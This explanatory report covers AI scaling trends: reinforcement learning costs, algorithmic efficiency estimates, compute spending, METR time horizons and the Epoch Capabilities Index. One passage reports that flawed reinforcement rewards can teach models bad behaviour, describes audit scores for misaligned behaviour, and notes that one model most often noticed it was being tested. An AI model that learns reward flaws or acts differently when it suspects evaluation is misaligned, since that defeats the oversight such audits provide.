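Reinforcement learning doesn't need more human text, because the model writes its own attempts. It also teaches the model to reason at greater length. Developers therefore have two more ways to use compute. They can do more reinforcement learning before release, and they can have the model reason longer each time somebody asks a question.

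When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it published charts of the model's accuracy on a mathematics contest against the compute used in training and the compute used to answer. In both charts, accuracy rose in a roughly straight line with compute on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain took several times as much compute as the last. On the first set of ARC puzzles, o3 likewise gained only about five percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute.

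Ord, a persistent critic of these costs, pointed out that a logarithmic axis makes progress look steady even when its cost is rising exponentially. In 2025 he compared the slopes of OpenAI's two charts and estimated that, for the same gain, reinforcement learning needs compute to grow by about twice as many orders of magnitude as longer reasoning does. An improvement that takes 100 times as much reasoning would therefore take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. But longer reasoning adds to the cost of every use, whereas a laboratory pays for training once.

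Ord also argued that reinforcement learning is a very inefficient way for a model to gain information. In pretraining, a model learns from every token, but in reinforcement learning it may write 10,000 tokens before it gets feedback on whether the answer was right, which is at most one bit of information. For a model with Chinchilla's loss, an ordinary token carries about 2.8 bits, so by this count pretraining provides about 28,000 times as much information per token.

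That comparison exaggerates the difference, because most of the information in ordinary text is unpredictable detail that no model can learn. If we count only the loss above the floor set by that detail, each token gives Chinchilla about 0.23 bits, and the ratio drops to roughly 2,300. The single bit from reinforcement learning is also more useful than most, because it shows whether the model solved the problem.

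A stronger reply is that early reinforcement learning used so little compute that multiplying it many times over still cost little. The gains were large. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. This reply weakens as reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of the budget, because another hundredfold increase would then be expensive. Ord's criticism is therefore a better argument against extrapolating the gains of 2024 and 2025 than against the gains themselves.

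Better results also don't always require longer reasoning. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra did almost as well with its reasoning effort set to "none" as at its best. Even very long reasoning can be worth its cost when the answer is valuable enough. The estimated computing cost of one of OpenAI's solutions to open mathematical problems is high for a chatbot's reply, but far less than a mathematician's salary for the months such a problem might otherwise take.

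## What has been multiplying: compute, spending and efficiency

A power law turns steady multiplication of compute into a steady fall in loss, so this kind of progress lasts only while something keeps multiplying. Effective compute has three factors:

effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Their yearly growth rates multiply too.

### Why the 3.4-month doubling did not last

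Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, published the best-known early measurement in *AI and compute* (2018). They found that the compute used in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold between the 2012 ImageNet network and AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017. It doubled every 3.4 months, or grew about 11.5-fold a year. Moore's law, the long-running trend in chip density, has a two-year doubling time and would have produced only a sevenfold increase over the same period.

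Growth in training compute soon slowed. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, used roughly twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, whereas the old trend implied more than 500 times as much. Across a larger collection of systems from 2012 to 2022, compute doubled every 5.7 months. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that compute for the largest models was growing four- to fivefold a year, and it later estimated about fivefold a year for leading language models since 2020.

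Compute was easy to increase at first because early experiments were tiny. The 2012 network trained on two graphics processors, and a large company already owned enough machines to use many times more. After that, developers had to pay for most of the growth. Carey (2018) warned within weeks of OpenAI's analysis that experiments growing this fast would quickly become unaffordable. If compute grows 11.5-fold a year and operations per dollar only 1.4-fold, the cost of the largest run rises about eightfold a year. At that rate, it would go from $10 million to $1 trillion in about five and a half years.

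Chips have improved far more slowly than compute has grown, so most of the growth in compute has come from spending more money. Marius Hobbhahn and colleagues found in 2023 that the computing speed per dollar of machine-learning chips doubled about every 2.1 years, or grew 1.4-fold a year. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the cost of chips and energy for the largest training runs had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Multiplying the two rates gives 3.4-fold growth in compute a year, a little below Epoch AI's figure. Some of the difference probably comes from a switch to less precise arithmetic, which lets the same chip do more operations per second.

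### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

The basic way to measure efficiency gains is to compare how much compute it took to reach the same performance in different years. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown (2020) trained later image networks until they matched the 2012 network's accuracy on ImageNet. By 2019 this took 44 times less compute, which means the compute needed had halved every 16 months.

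In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Retraining hundreds of models would have been too expensive, so they fitted a scaling law to more than 200 published results from that period. In their scaling law, each parameter and each token of text counts for more every year. They also concluded that larger models and datasets had contributed more to progress than better methods had.

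In December 2025 another team led by Ho estimated efficiency gains from test scores instead of loss. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* places models and tests on a single scale of ability and difficulty, even if the models took different tests. The team then compared newer and older models of equal ability and estimated that efficiency grew about sixfold a year.

| Estimate | What has to stay equal | Gain per year | Doubling time |
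|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (2020) | Accuracy on ImageNet | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss on standard texts | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Ability across many tests | 6-fold | 4.6 months |

The rising estimates don't show that efficiency gains have sped up, because each measures something different. Reinforcement learning and better training data also raise test scores, though they may hardly change a model's loss on standard texts.

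### Gains that appear only at large scale

All three estimates treat efficiency as a multiplier that applies at any size. Hans Gundlach and colleagues questioned this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They took the earlier research to imply a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, then removed the main innovations one at a time from small models to measure each one's contribution. Together, these innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and others described in the literature accounted for less than a further tenfold gain.

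Most of the missing gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, with transformers. The advantage of transformers grows with compute, because their loss falls along a steeper power law. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls as C^(−p) for the old design and C^(−q) for the new one, where C is compute measured in multiples of the point at which the designs perform equally. To match the new design, the old one needs C^(q/p) units of compute, so the efficiency gain is

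C^(q/p − 1)

If q is 1.2 times p, the same algorithm gives a tenfold gain at C = 100,000 and a hundredfold gain at C = 10 billion. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 6,930-fold gain by extrapolating their experiments to large models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which draws on their work, names only one big correction to how developers set up transformers, the 2022 change in the balance between model size and the amount of training text.

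A university group with a small budget has gained far less from a decade of research than the largest companies have. The factors in effective compute are also not independent, because much of the transformer's advantage would never have appeared if compute had stopped growing in 2017.

### What happens if spending stops rising

Suppose physical compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows twelvefold. If cheaper chips account for 1.4-fold of the growth in physical compute, spending must grow about 2.9-fold a year. The table shows what happens if spending levels off. In the last row, efficiency also improves more slowly, because researchers have less new compute for experiments and fewer gains from scale.

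| Case | Compute per year | Efficiency per year | Effective compute per year | Doubling time | Total growth in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending keeps rising | ×4 | ×3 | ×12 | 3.3 months | 249,000-fold |
| Spending is flat | ×1.4 | ×3 | ×4.2 | 5.8 months | 1,300-fold |
| Spending is flat and efficiency gains slow | ×1.4 | ×1.7 | ×2.4 | 9.6 months | 76-fold |

Effective compute grows exponentially in every row, but after five years the first case has more than 3,000 times as much as the last. The difference in ability would be much smaller. If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds five points to a test score, the three cases gain 5.4, 3.1 and 1.9 points a year. An end to the spending boom would therefore slow progress considerably but not stop it.

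### Better Claude models without giant training runs

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in models' abilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the best available, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's disclosure of loss curves, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any training run exceeding that amount.

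Anthropic's figure is far below the historical trend. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. At fourfold growth a year, the largest training run at the end of 2026 would take about 3.6 × 10²⁷, or 36 times Anthropic's figure. Other companies may have used that much compute, but training the best models evidently doesn't require it.

Because the claim covers only "most" models, the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could still have exceeded 10²⁶ FLOPs, as the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. The low figures may also be peculiar to Anthropic. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish believes the company trains more efficiently than its rivals, though he doesn't have their data, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*.

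Progress can be expensive even when the final training run is small. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since laboratories also need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Of that, 27% went on serving paid use, and the other $6.5 billion went on training, research, free users and other costs.

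A run of 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $140 million on Nvidia's H100 chips, assuming $2 per chip-hour and 40% of the chips' top speed. The $6.5 billion could pay for more than 40 such runs. So some of the gains Kaplan credits to better algorithms came from heavy spending on the search for them. If that spending stopped rising, efficiency might improve more slowly too, as in the last row of the table.

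### Perplexity as a measure of progress

The compute used in a single training run has become a poor guide to a model's ability, so OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed tracking perplexity instead. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the average loss per token, also called log-perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens.

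| Model | Log-perplexity on OpenAI's code | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Unreleased OpenAI model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 |

Microsoft's figure, which Mowshowitz reproduces, is directly comparable because Microsoft used the same code and split it into tokens the same way. Anthropic's published losses come from different measurements, so only their trend is useful here. They fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 in February 2025, 0.250 in April 2026 and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November. The rate of decline rose from about 0.018 a year in the first period to 0.025 in the second and 0.043 in the third. The last rate overstates the acceleration because it compares a released model with an unreleased one. The best released model, Claude Fable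 5.2, has a loss of 0.237, about half as far below April's level as the unreleased model's.

OpenAI acknowledges that nobody knows the lowest possible loss on its code. If it is 0.6, GPT-6.2 Astra has removed about half of GPT-4's avoidable loss. If it is 0.3, the model has removed about a quarter. GPT-6.2 Astra could therefore be close to the limit or far from it.

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but objects to Pachocki's suggestion of using it as a common limit on development. One objection is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so a limit based on it would stop GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Another is that developers could easily raise a model's measured loss without weakening the finished product, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining. They would give up almost nothing by doing this, because customers don't pay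 for low pretraining loss.

His remaining objection is that a limit would push laboratories towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models. Flaws in how that training rewards a model can teach it bad behaviour. In Anthropic's automated audits for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest of four recent models, scored 3.19 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. Kaplan treats this result as preliminary because Fable was also the most likely of the four to notice that it was being tested. Anthropic also warns that laboratories could use a pause in pretraining to look for better training methods, as Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

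The first objection is serious, and it is the only one that matters much for measuring past progress, since laboratories had no reason to make their loss look worse before anyone proposed a limit. According to 机器之心, Cotra and Denain found that the sharp acceleration in OpenAI's loss since early 2026 came without a similar acceleration in its models' scores on a broad index of tests.

### Money, chips and power

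The companies are borrowing heavily to pay for growth. Világgazdaság puts AI-related debt issued in 2026 at more than $500 billion. The giant cloud companies issued $279 billion of it, over two and a half times their total for 2025. Investors are becoming choosier. In three months, the extra interest they demand for the risk of lending to CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose by 5.57 percentage points, and for Oracle it rose by 1.78 points. OpenAI may spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year, a shortfall about 80% larger than it earlier forecast, although its expected revenue has risen to $35 billion.

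Developers' total spending can't keep growing as fast as the cost of training runs has. Meta expects capital spending of $135 to $145 billion in 2026, according to Exame's *Esse jovem de 16 anos fez o Claude criar slides* (2026). If that grew 2.4-fold a year, as the cost of training runs has, it would reach about $1.9 trillion by 2029. Spending on a training run can grow faster than its developer's budget only until it takes up the whole budget.

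The supply of chips leaves similarly limited room for growth. Epoch AI estimates that the world had computing power equal to about 16 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million. If the three took over the rest, their compute would grow a little more than fourfold, which is about one year's growth at the usual rate. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as factories made new chips.

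Power could become the tightest limit. Epoch AI has found that the power needed for the largest training runs roughly doubles each year, even though chips do more work per watt. At that rate, if a run draws 100 megawatts today, its equivalent in five years would draw 3.2 gigawatts, about the output of three large nuclear reactors. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI nevertheless judged a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations feasible by the end of the decade. Such a run would use 10,000 times GPT-4's compute and require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment.

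Developers may also slow down on purpose. Anthropic has postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, until January 2027, to work on safety. A slowdown for such reasons wouldn't confirm the critics' claim that deep learning itself runs out of improvements.

### Whether AI research speeds itself up

AI models now help to find methods that make their successors more efficient. This could make efficiency grow faster, but new ideas may also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) documented this for chips. Keeping up with Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s, and chips kept improving at about the same rate only because research effort kept growing.

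If each doubling of AI efficiency also doubles the pace of research, but each new doubling needs k times as much research as the last, then each doubling takes k/2 times as long as the one before.

| Research needed for each further doubling | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 8 months | 6 months | 4.5 months | 3.4 months |
| 2 times as much | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months |
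| 3 times as much | 8 months | 12 months | 18 months | 27 months |

In the first row, infinitely many doublings would occur within 32 months. That is impossible, so some other limit would apply, most likely the compute available for experiments. In the middle row, AI makes an enormous contribution, but the growth rate stays the same.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. This could mean either that AI had added little to the research, or that it had added enough to offset the growing difficulty of that research.

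Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. AI's contribution may have grown between the October report and the interview, or he may have been describing help already included in that report. OpenAI gave AI only a small share of the credit for its own acceleration, but it does report that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models. Pachocki thinks a sudden run of discoveries about pretraining, much like the recent one in mathematics, is conceivable as early as 2027.

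The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the feedback to be strong. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the forecasters thought AI that could replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down substantially. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. Exame reports that Claude led 26% of the AI research and development work measured in August by Anthropic's own experimental index. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision. Neither figure shows how much harder the remaining ideas are to find.

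The technologist Ramez Naam doubts that AI is contributing as much as such forecasts assume. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that they rely on tidy, automatically marked tasks, while research inside the companies is much messier. OpenAI's internal data show how long a task its models can complete with 80% reliability in real work. From June to October, that length grew much more slowly than the AI 2027 scenario (an earlier forecast by the same group) or an extrapolation of METR's time horizons would predict.

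Four months is a short period, and Naam's data measure the length of tasks, not the speed of research. A model that completes only short tasks could still help a great deal by running thousands of them. Success in pretraining research is also easy to recognise, because the loss falls, and in this respect the field resembles mathematics, where AI has done best. But testing an idea about pretraining usually means training a model, which costs far more than a failed proof.

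Algorithmic gains that appear only at scale also complicate the forecasts. If much of the measured progress in algorithms came from larger training runs, AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would achieve less than past progress suggests. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this but thinks the effect is small. Comparing methods ten years apart mixes the effects of research and scale, but he guesses that companies compare methods every few months, and compute changes much less in that time. He has asked them to publish the measurements that would show whether he is right.

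## Measured ability over time

No single test can track models' ability for long. Most tests saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, and a test hard enough for today's models would have given every 2020 model a score near zero. To get around this, METR measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, and Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index.

### How METR turns task length into a score

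Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR described the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* in March 2025. They gave the same tasks, nearly all in software, to AI models and to skilled people, and timed the people. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three tests because no existing one was both easy enough for GPT-2, from 2019, and hard enough for the models of 2025. The easiest consists of 66 single steps that take a developer between 1 and 30 seconds, and the hardest consists of research problems on which most experts can make some progress in eight hours.

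Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis describe one of the longest tasks in *The latest AI scaling graph*. The solver has to write code that matches payments across time zones and currencies without processing any twice. The instructions are 3,000 words long, and the average human time in METR's data is 23 hours and 37 minutes.

The length of a task, t, is the average time of the people who completed it. The model then attempts all the tasks, and METR finds the values of h and β for which this curve best matches its successes and failures:

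P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the model's time horizon. It measures how long the work takes a person, not how long the model can run. β describes how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that the same curve gives an 80% horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two points imply a β of about 0.58, so each doubling of a task's length cut the odds of success by about a third.

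### A doubling time that depends on the starting year

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They also saw signs that it had grown faster since 2024, but these were based on few models.

Over two years, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 11, while a four-month doubling time multiplies it by 64. If models could do one-hour tasks at the start, they would be able to do 11-hour tasks two years later at the slower rate and 64-hour tasks, or eight working days, at the faster rate.

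In January 2026, METR (2026) released a revised suite of 228 tasks, up from 170, and re-tested 14 models. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The last column of the table shows two years of growth at the revised rates.

| Trend fitted to models since | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, revised suite | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 13-fold |
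| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 48-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 300-fold |

METR rounds 196 days, about six and a half months, up to seven months. The top row could hardly change, because METR reused the old estimates for all models from before 2023 without re-testing them.

Part of the speed-up in the other two rows came from the change in tasks. On the new suite, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. This made the trend steeper even though the models were the same. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and it considers the new suite better overall. It puts the doubling time since 2023 at between 107 and 161 days, so even the upper end is shorter than the original seven months.

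### The latest estimates and their error bars

The ranges for individual models are much wider. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the figure for Opus 4.6, and the others are from METR's revised suite.

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
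| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The method needs both tasks that a model solves and tasks that it fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few were left to set an upper limit on its ability. Lee reports that David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

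Uncertainty about one model's horizon can greatly change the estimated pace of progress. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, the measured horizon doubled every 97 days. If Opus 4.6's true horizon is at the low end of its range, the doubling time was 149 days, and if it is at the high end, 57 days.

By May 2026 the top estimate had reached 16 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, and commentators were saying the model had "broken" the graph. METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, adds tasks that are more open-ended than those in the original suite or would take people far longer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that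 need judgement than at coding.

METR is also trying out a measure that can't run out of hard tasks. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a person and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below that budget, and the person is cheaper above it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People in the contest spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, a rough estimate based mostly on interviews with two contributors. Six AI models had up to $10,000 each, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real progress, with speed gains of about 1% and 1.5% respectively.

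### Errors in the human times

Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its own peers. METR acknowledges that it timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the completion times for the rest.

This matters a lot for the horizons but less for their growth. If every human time is too long by the same factor c, then every horizon is too long by that factor, and

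log₂(c × h) = log₂ c + log₂ h

so the line on the chart moves up or down without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this by rerunning METR's analysis with uncertain human times. An error as large as the typical difference between one person and another changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR also leaves out people who failed a task, and taking them into account lengthened the horizons by 28 to 47%. But in every variation, the doubling time moved by less than 10%.

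ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR biased its times by using more skilled people for the harder tasks. An error that grows with task length changes the slope. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 200-fold in just under three years, doubling every 138 days. If METR's times for the longest tasks were four times too long relative to those for the short ones, two of the doublings would disappear and the doubling time would be 187 days. If they were too short, the true doubling time would be less than 138 days. Because so few of the long tasks were timed, such errors are the biggest threat to METR's estimate of the growth rate.

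### What success half the time leaves out

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argues that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the main problem with these models has always been reliability. We can use METR's curve to roughly estimate the horizon at higher success rates. The last three rows of this table extend the curve for Opus 4.5, using estimates from the old suite.

| Required success rate | Longest task |
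|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes |
| 95% | 2 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds |

The bottom rows shouldn't be taken literally, because the model surely does some kinds of longer task more reliably than they indicate, and a few odd failures on very short tasks can flatten the whole curve. METR's suite can't measure 99% reliability well, since a single faulty task would spoil the result. Still, the lower rows are the relevant ones for somebody who wants to hand over work without checking it.

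If β stays the same from one model to the next, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon and doubles just as fast. Witkin accepts that the two have grown at similar rates. But when Opus 4.5 set a record for the 50% horizon, its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models. According to Naam, Claude Mythos Preview had reached an 80% horizon of four hours by early 2026.

Marcus also points out that the tasks are all software tasks. METR acknowledged this in the original study, which lists several ways its tasks differ from real ones. A program can score every answer, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. METR's main reply has been to test other kinds of work. In July 2025, Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng estimated horizons from existing tests in several fields. In mathematics and science, the horizons were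 about as long as in software. For operating a computer through its screen, they were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate.

Results on the new open-ended tasks support the critics more clearly. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks lack the automatic checks that reinforcement learning relies on.

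Naam puts the 80% horizon on real work inside AI companies at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, which is 41 and 33 times shorter than METR's benchmark trend implies. Part of the gap arises because METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. A task that takes METR's programmers two hours could therefore count as a 12-minute task inside a company.

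### Joining many tests into one index

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers more kinds of test than METR's suite, though mathematics and programming still make up much of it. It gives each model an ability θ and each test a difficulty b. The expected score is

score = σ(a(θ − b))

where σ again squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and a describes how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%.

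Models that take different tests can still be compared, as long as the tests overlap. Suppose a is 1 for three tests. Model A takes only the easy and medium tests and scores 88% and 50%, so the medium test is two units harder than the easy one. Model B takes only the medium and hard tests and scores 88% and 50%, so B is two units more able than A. The formula predicts that B would score 98% on the easy test and A would score 12% on the hard one.

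Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, but a rise of 10 points has a consistent meaning in terms of expected scores, as far as the formula holds. Epoch AI calls the work an early attempt. In November 2026 it switched to a Bayesian version of the method, which gives better-justified error ranges. The trends below use the earlier version.

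### A bend in 2024, or a slow year before it

In an April 2026 report, Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up. It fitted eight curves to the scores of models released up to a certain date, checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. The curves included a single straight line, two separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and several curves that steepen over time.

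Separate lines for reasoning models and other models fit best on three of the four measures, including the index and the logarithm of METR's horizons. Reasoning models jumped ahead immediately, then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Some of the steepening curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine an exact growth rate.

The exception was WeirdML, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, where a single line fitted the results best. Developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at conditions like these, which may explain why progress there did not speed up. But the test had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a speed-up would have been hard to detect.

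The trend lines on the index are based on very few models. Epoch AI counts only models that beat all earlier ones of their kind, which leaves 13 reasoning models and 10 others. The slope of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models depends heavily on GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 with a score of 126.2. No model passed it for nearly a year, which Mantell and Stewart call a record run at the top of the index. Without GPT-4, the slope for the other nine non-reasoning models is about 11 points a year, compared with 14 for reasoning models.

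There is no obviously correct way to treat that slow year. Leaving it out hides part of the history, but GPT-4 was an unusually large step, and a trend that starts from an unusually strong model will look slow. Epoch AI's April report still found a speed-up when it added GPT-3.5, from 2022. The sudden improvement of about five points when reasoning models arrived shows up with or without GPT-4. It is less certain how much faster progress has been since then.

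After the bend, the index rose steadily. It gained 14.8 points a year from o1-mini (September 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025), and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). By 1 September 2026 no model had beaten Fable 5's score of 162.5, which left the record 2.7 points below the line. That isn't yet evidence of a slowdown, since o1 had earlier held the record for longer.

### Anthropic's unreleased models

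Anthropic's own version of the index suggests another bend. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and reported on 5 November 2026 that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

The calculation fits one line before a chosen date and another after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. A low early slope therefore raises the result as much as a high late one. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the earlier pace was a third below normal, for example, progress since October 2025 has been only about 1.3 times the normal rate. METR also notes that the index consists of easily checked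 tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement.

The bend relies on models the public can't use. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 before METR added the newest internal models. With public models alone, one could argue that ability jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and that the pace otherwise stayed the same. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the internal models rule that out.

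Most of the tests in Anthropic's index were also too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score less certain, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the company's technical report. Anthropic's internal scores can't be compared directly with public ones.

The cause is also disputed. METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, with a lot of uncertainty, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. Naam replies that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. METR saw data that Naam and the economists didn't, but Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check which explanation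 is better.

### How the choice of scale shapes the trend

On METR's chart, every tenfold increase in task length counts as an equal step. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this with 228 tasks and 26 models, estimating how difficulty depends on the time a task takes humans without assuming the form of the relationship. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

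Models crossed this easy stretch just when their horizons seemed to start growing faster. In the revised suite, GPT-4o, from May 2024, has a horizon of about 5 minutes. The horizon doubled about every 80 days over the nine months from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then about every 113 days over the next nine months, to Opus 4.5. Each rate depends on only two models, but they suggest that part of the 2024 acceleration came from the scale. Doubling every 113 days is still much faster than doubling every seven months, so the scale doesn't explain all of it.

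Fithian's result also partly weakens an objection from Marcus and Davis, who consider human time a flawed measure of difficulty because many things that people do quickly are hard for machines. The METR tasks that took people longer were usually harder for models too. The result doesn't cover tasks unlike METR's, such as watching a new film and discussing its plot, which Marcus suggests a model with a 16-hour horizon may be unable to do.

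The index and the horizon mostly measure the same progress in different units. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months, which is also METR's estimate for the 50% horizon since 2023. So the index rises in a straight line while the horizon grows exponentially, and neither is the "true" shape of progress. Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours used Anthropic's index in a similar way to estimate that the best available models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate extrapolates well beyond the range in which METR had enough tasks to check it.

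People also fail more often on long tasks, so one could instead define a model's horizon as the task length at which its success rate falls below theirs. This definition can produce absurdly large numbers. Suppose a model's log-odds of success are 2 higher than people's on a one-minute task, and the gap shrinks by d each time the task's length doubles. The gap closes after 2/d doublings, so the horizon is 2^(2/d) minutes, which is very large when d is small.

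| Shrinkage per doubling (d) | Length at which people catch up |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 32 minutes |
| 0.2 | 17 hours |
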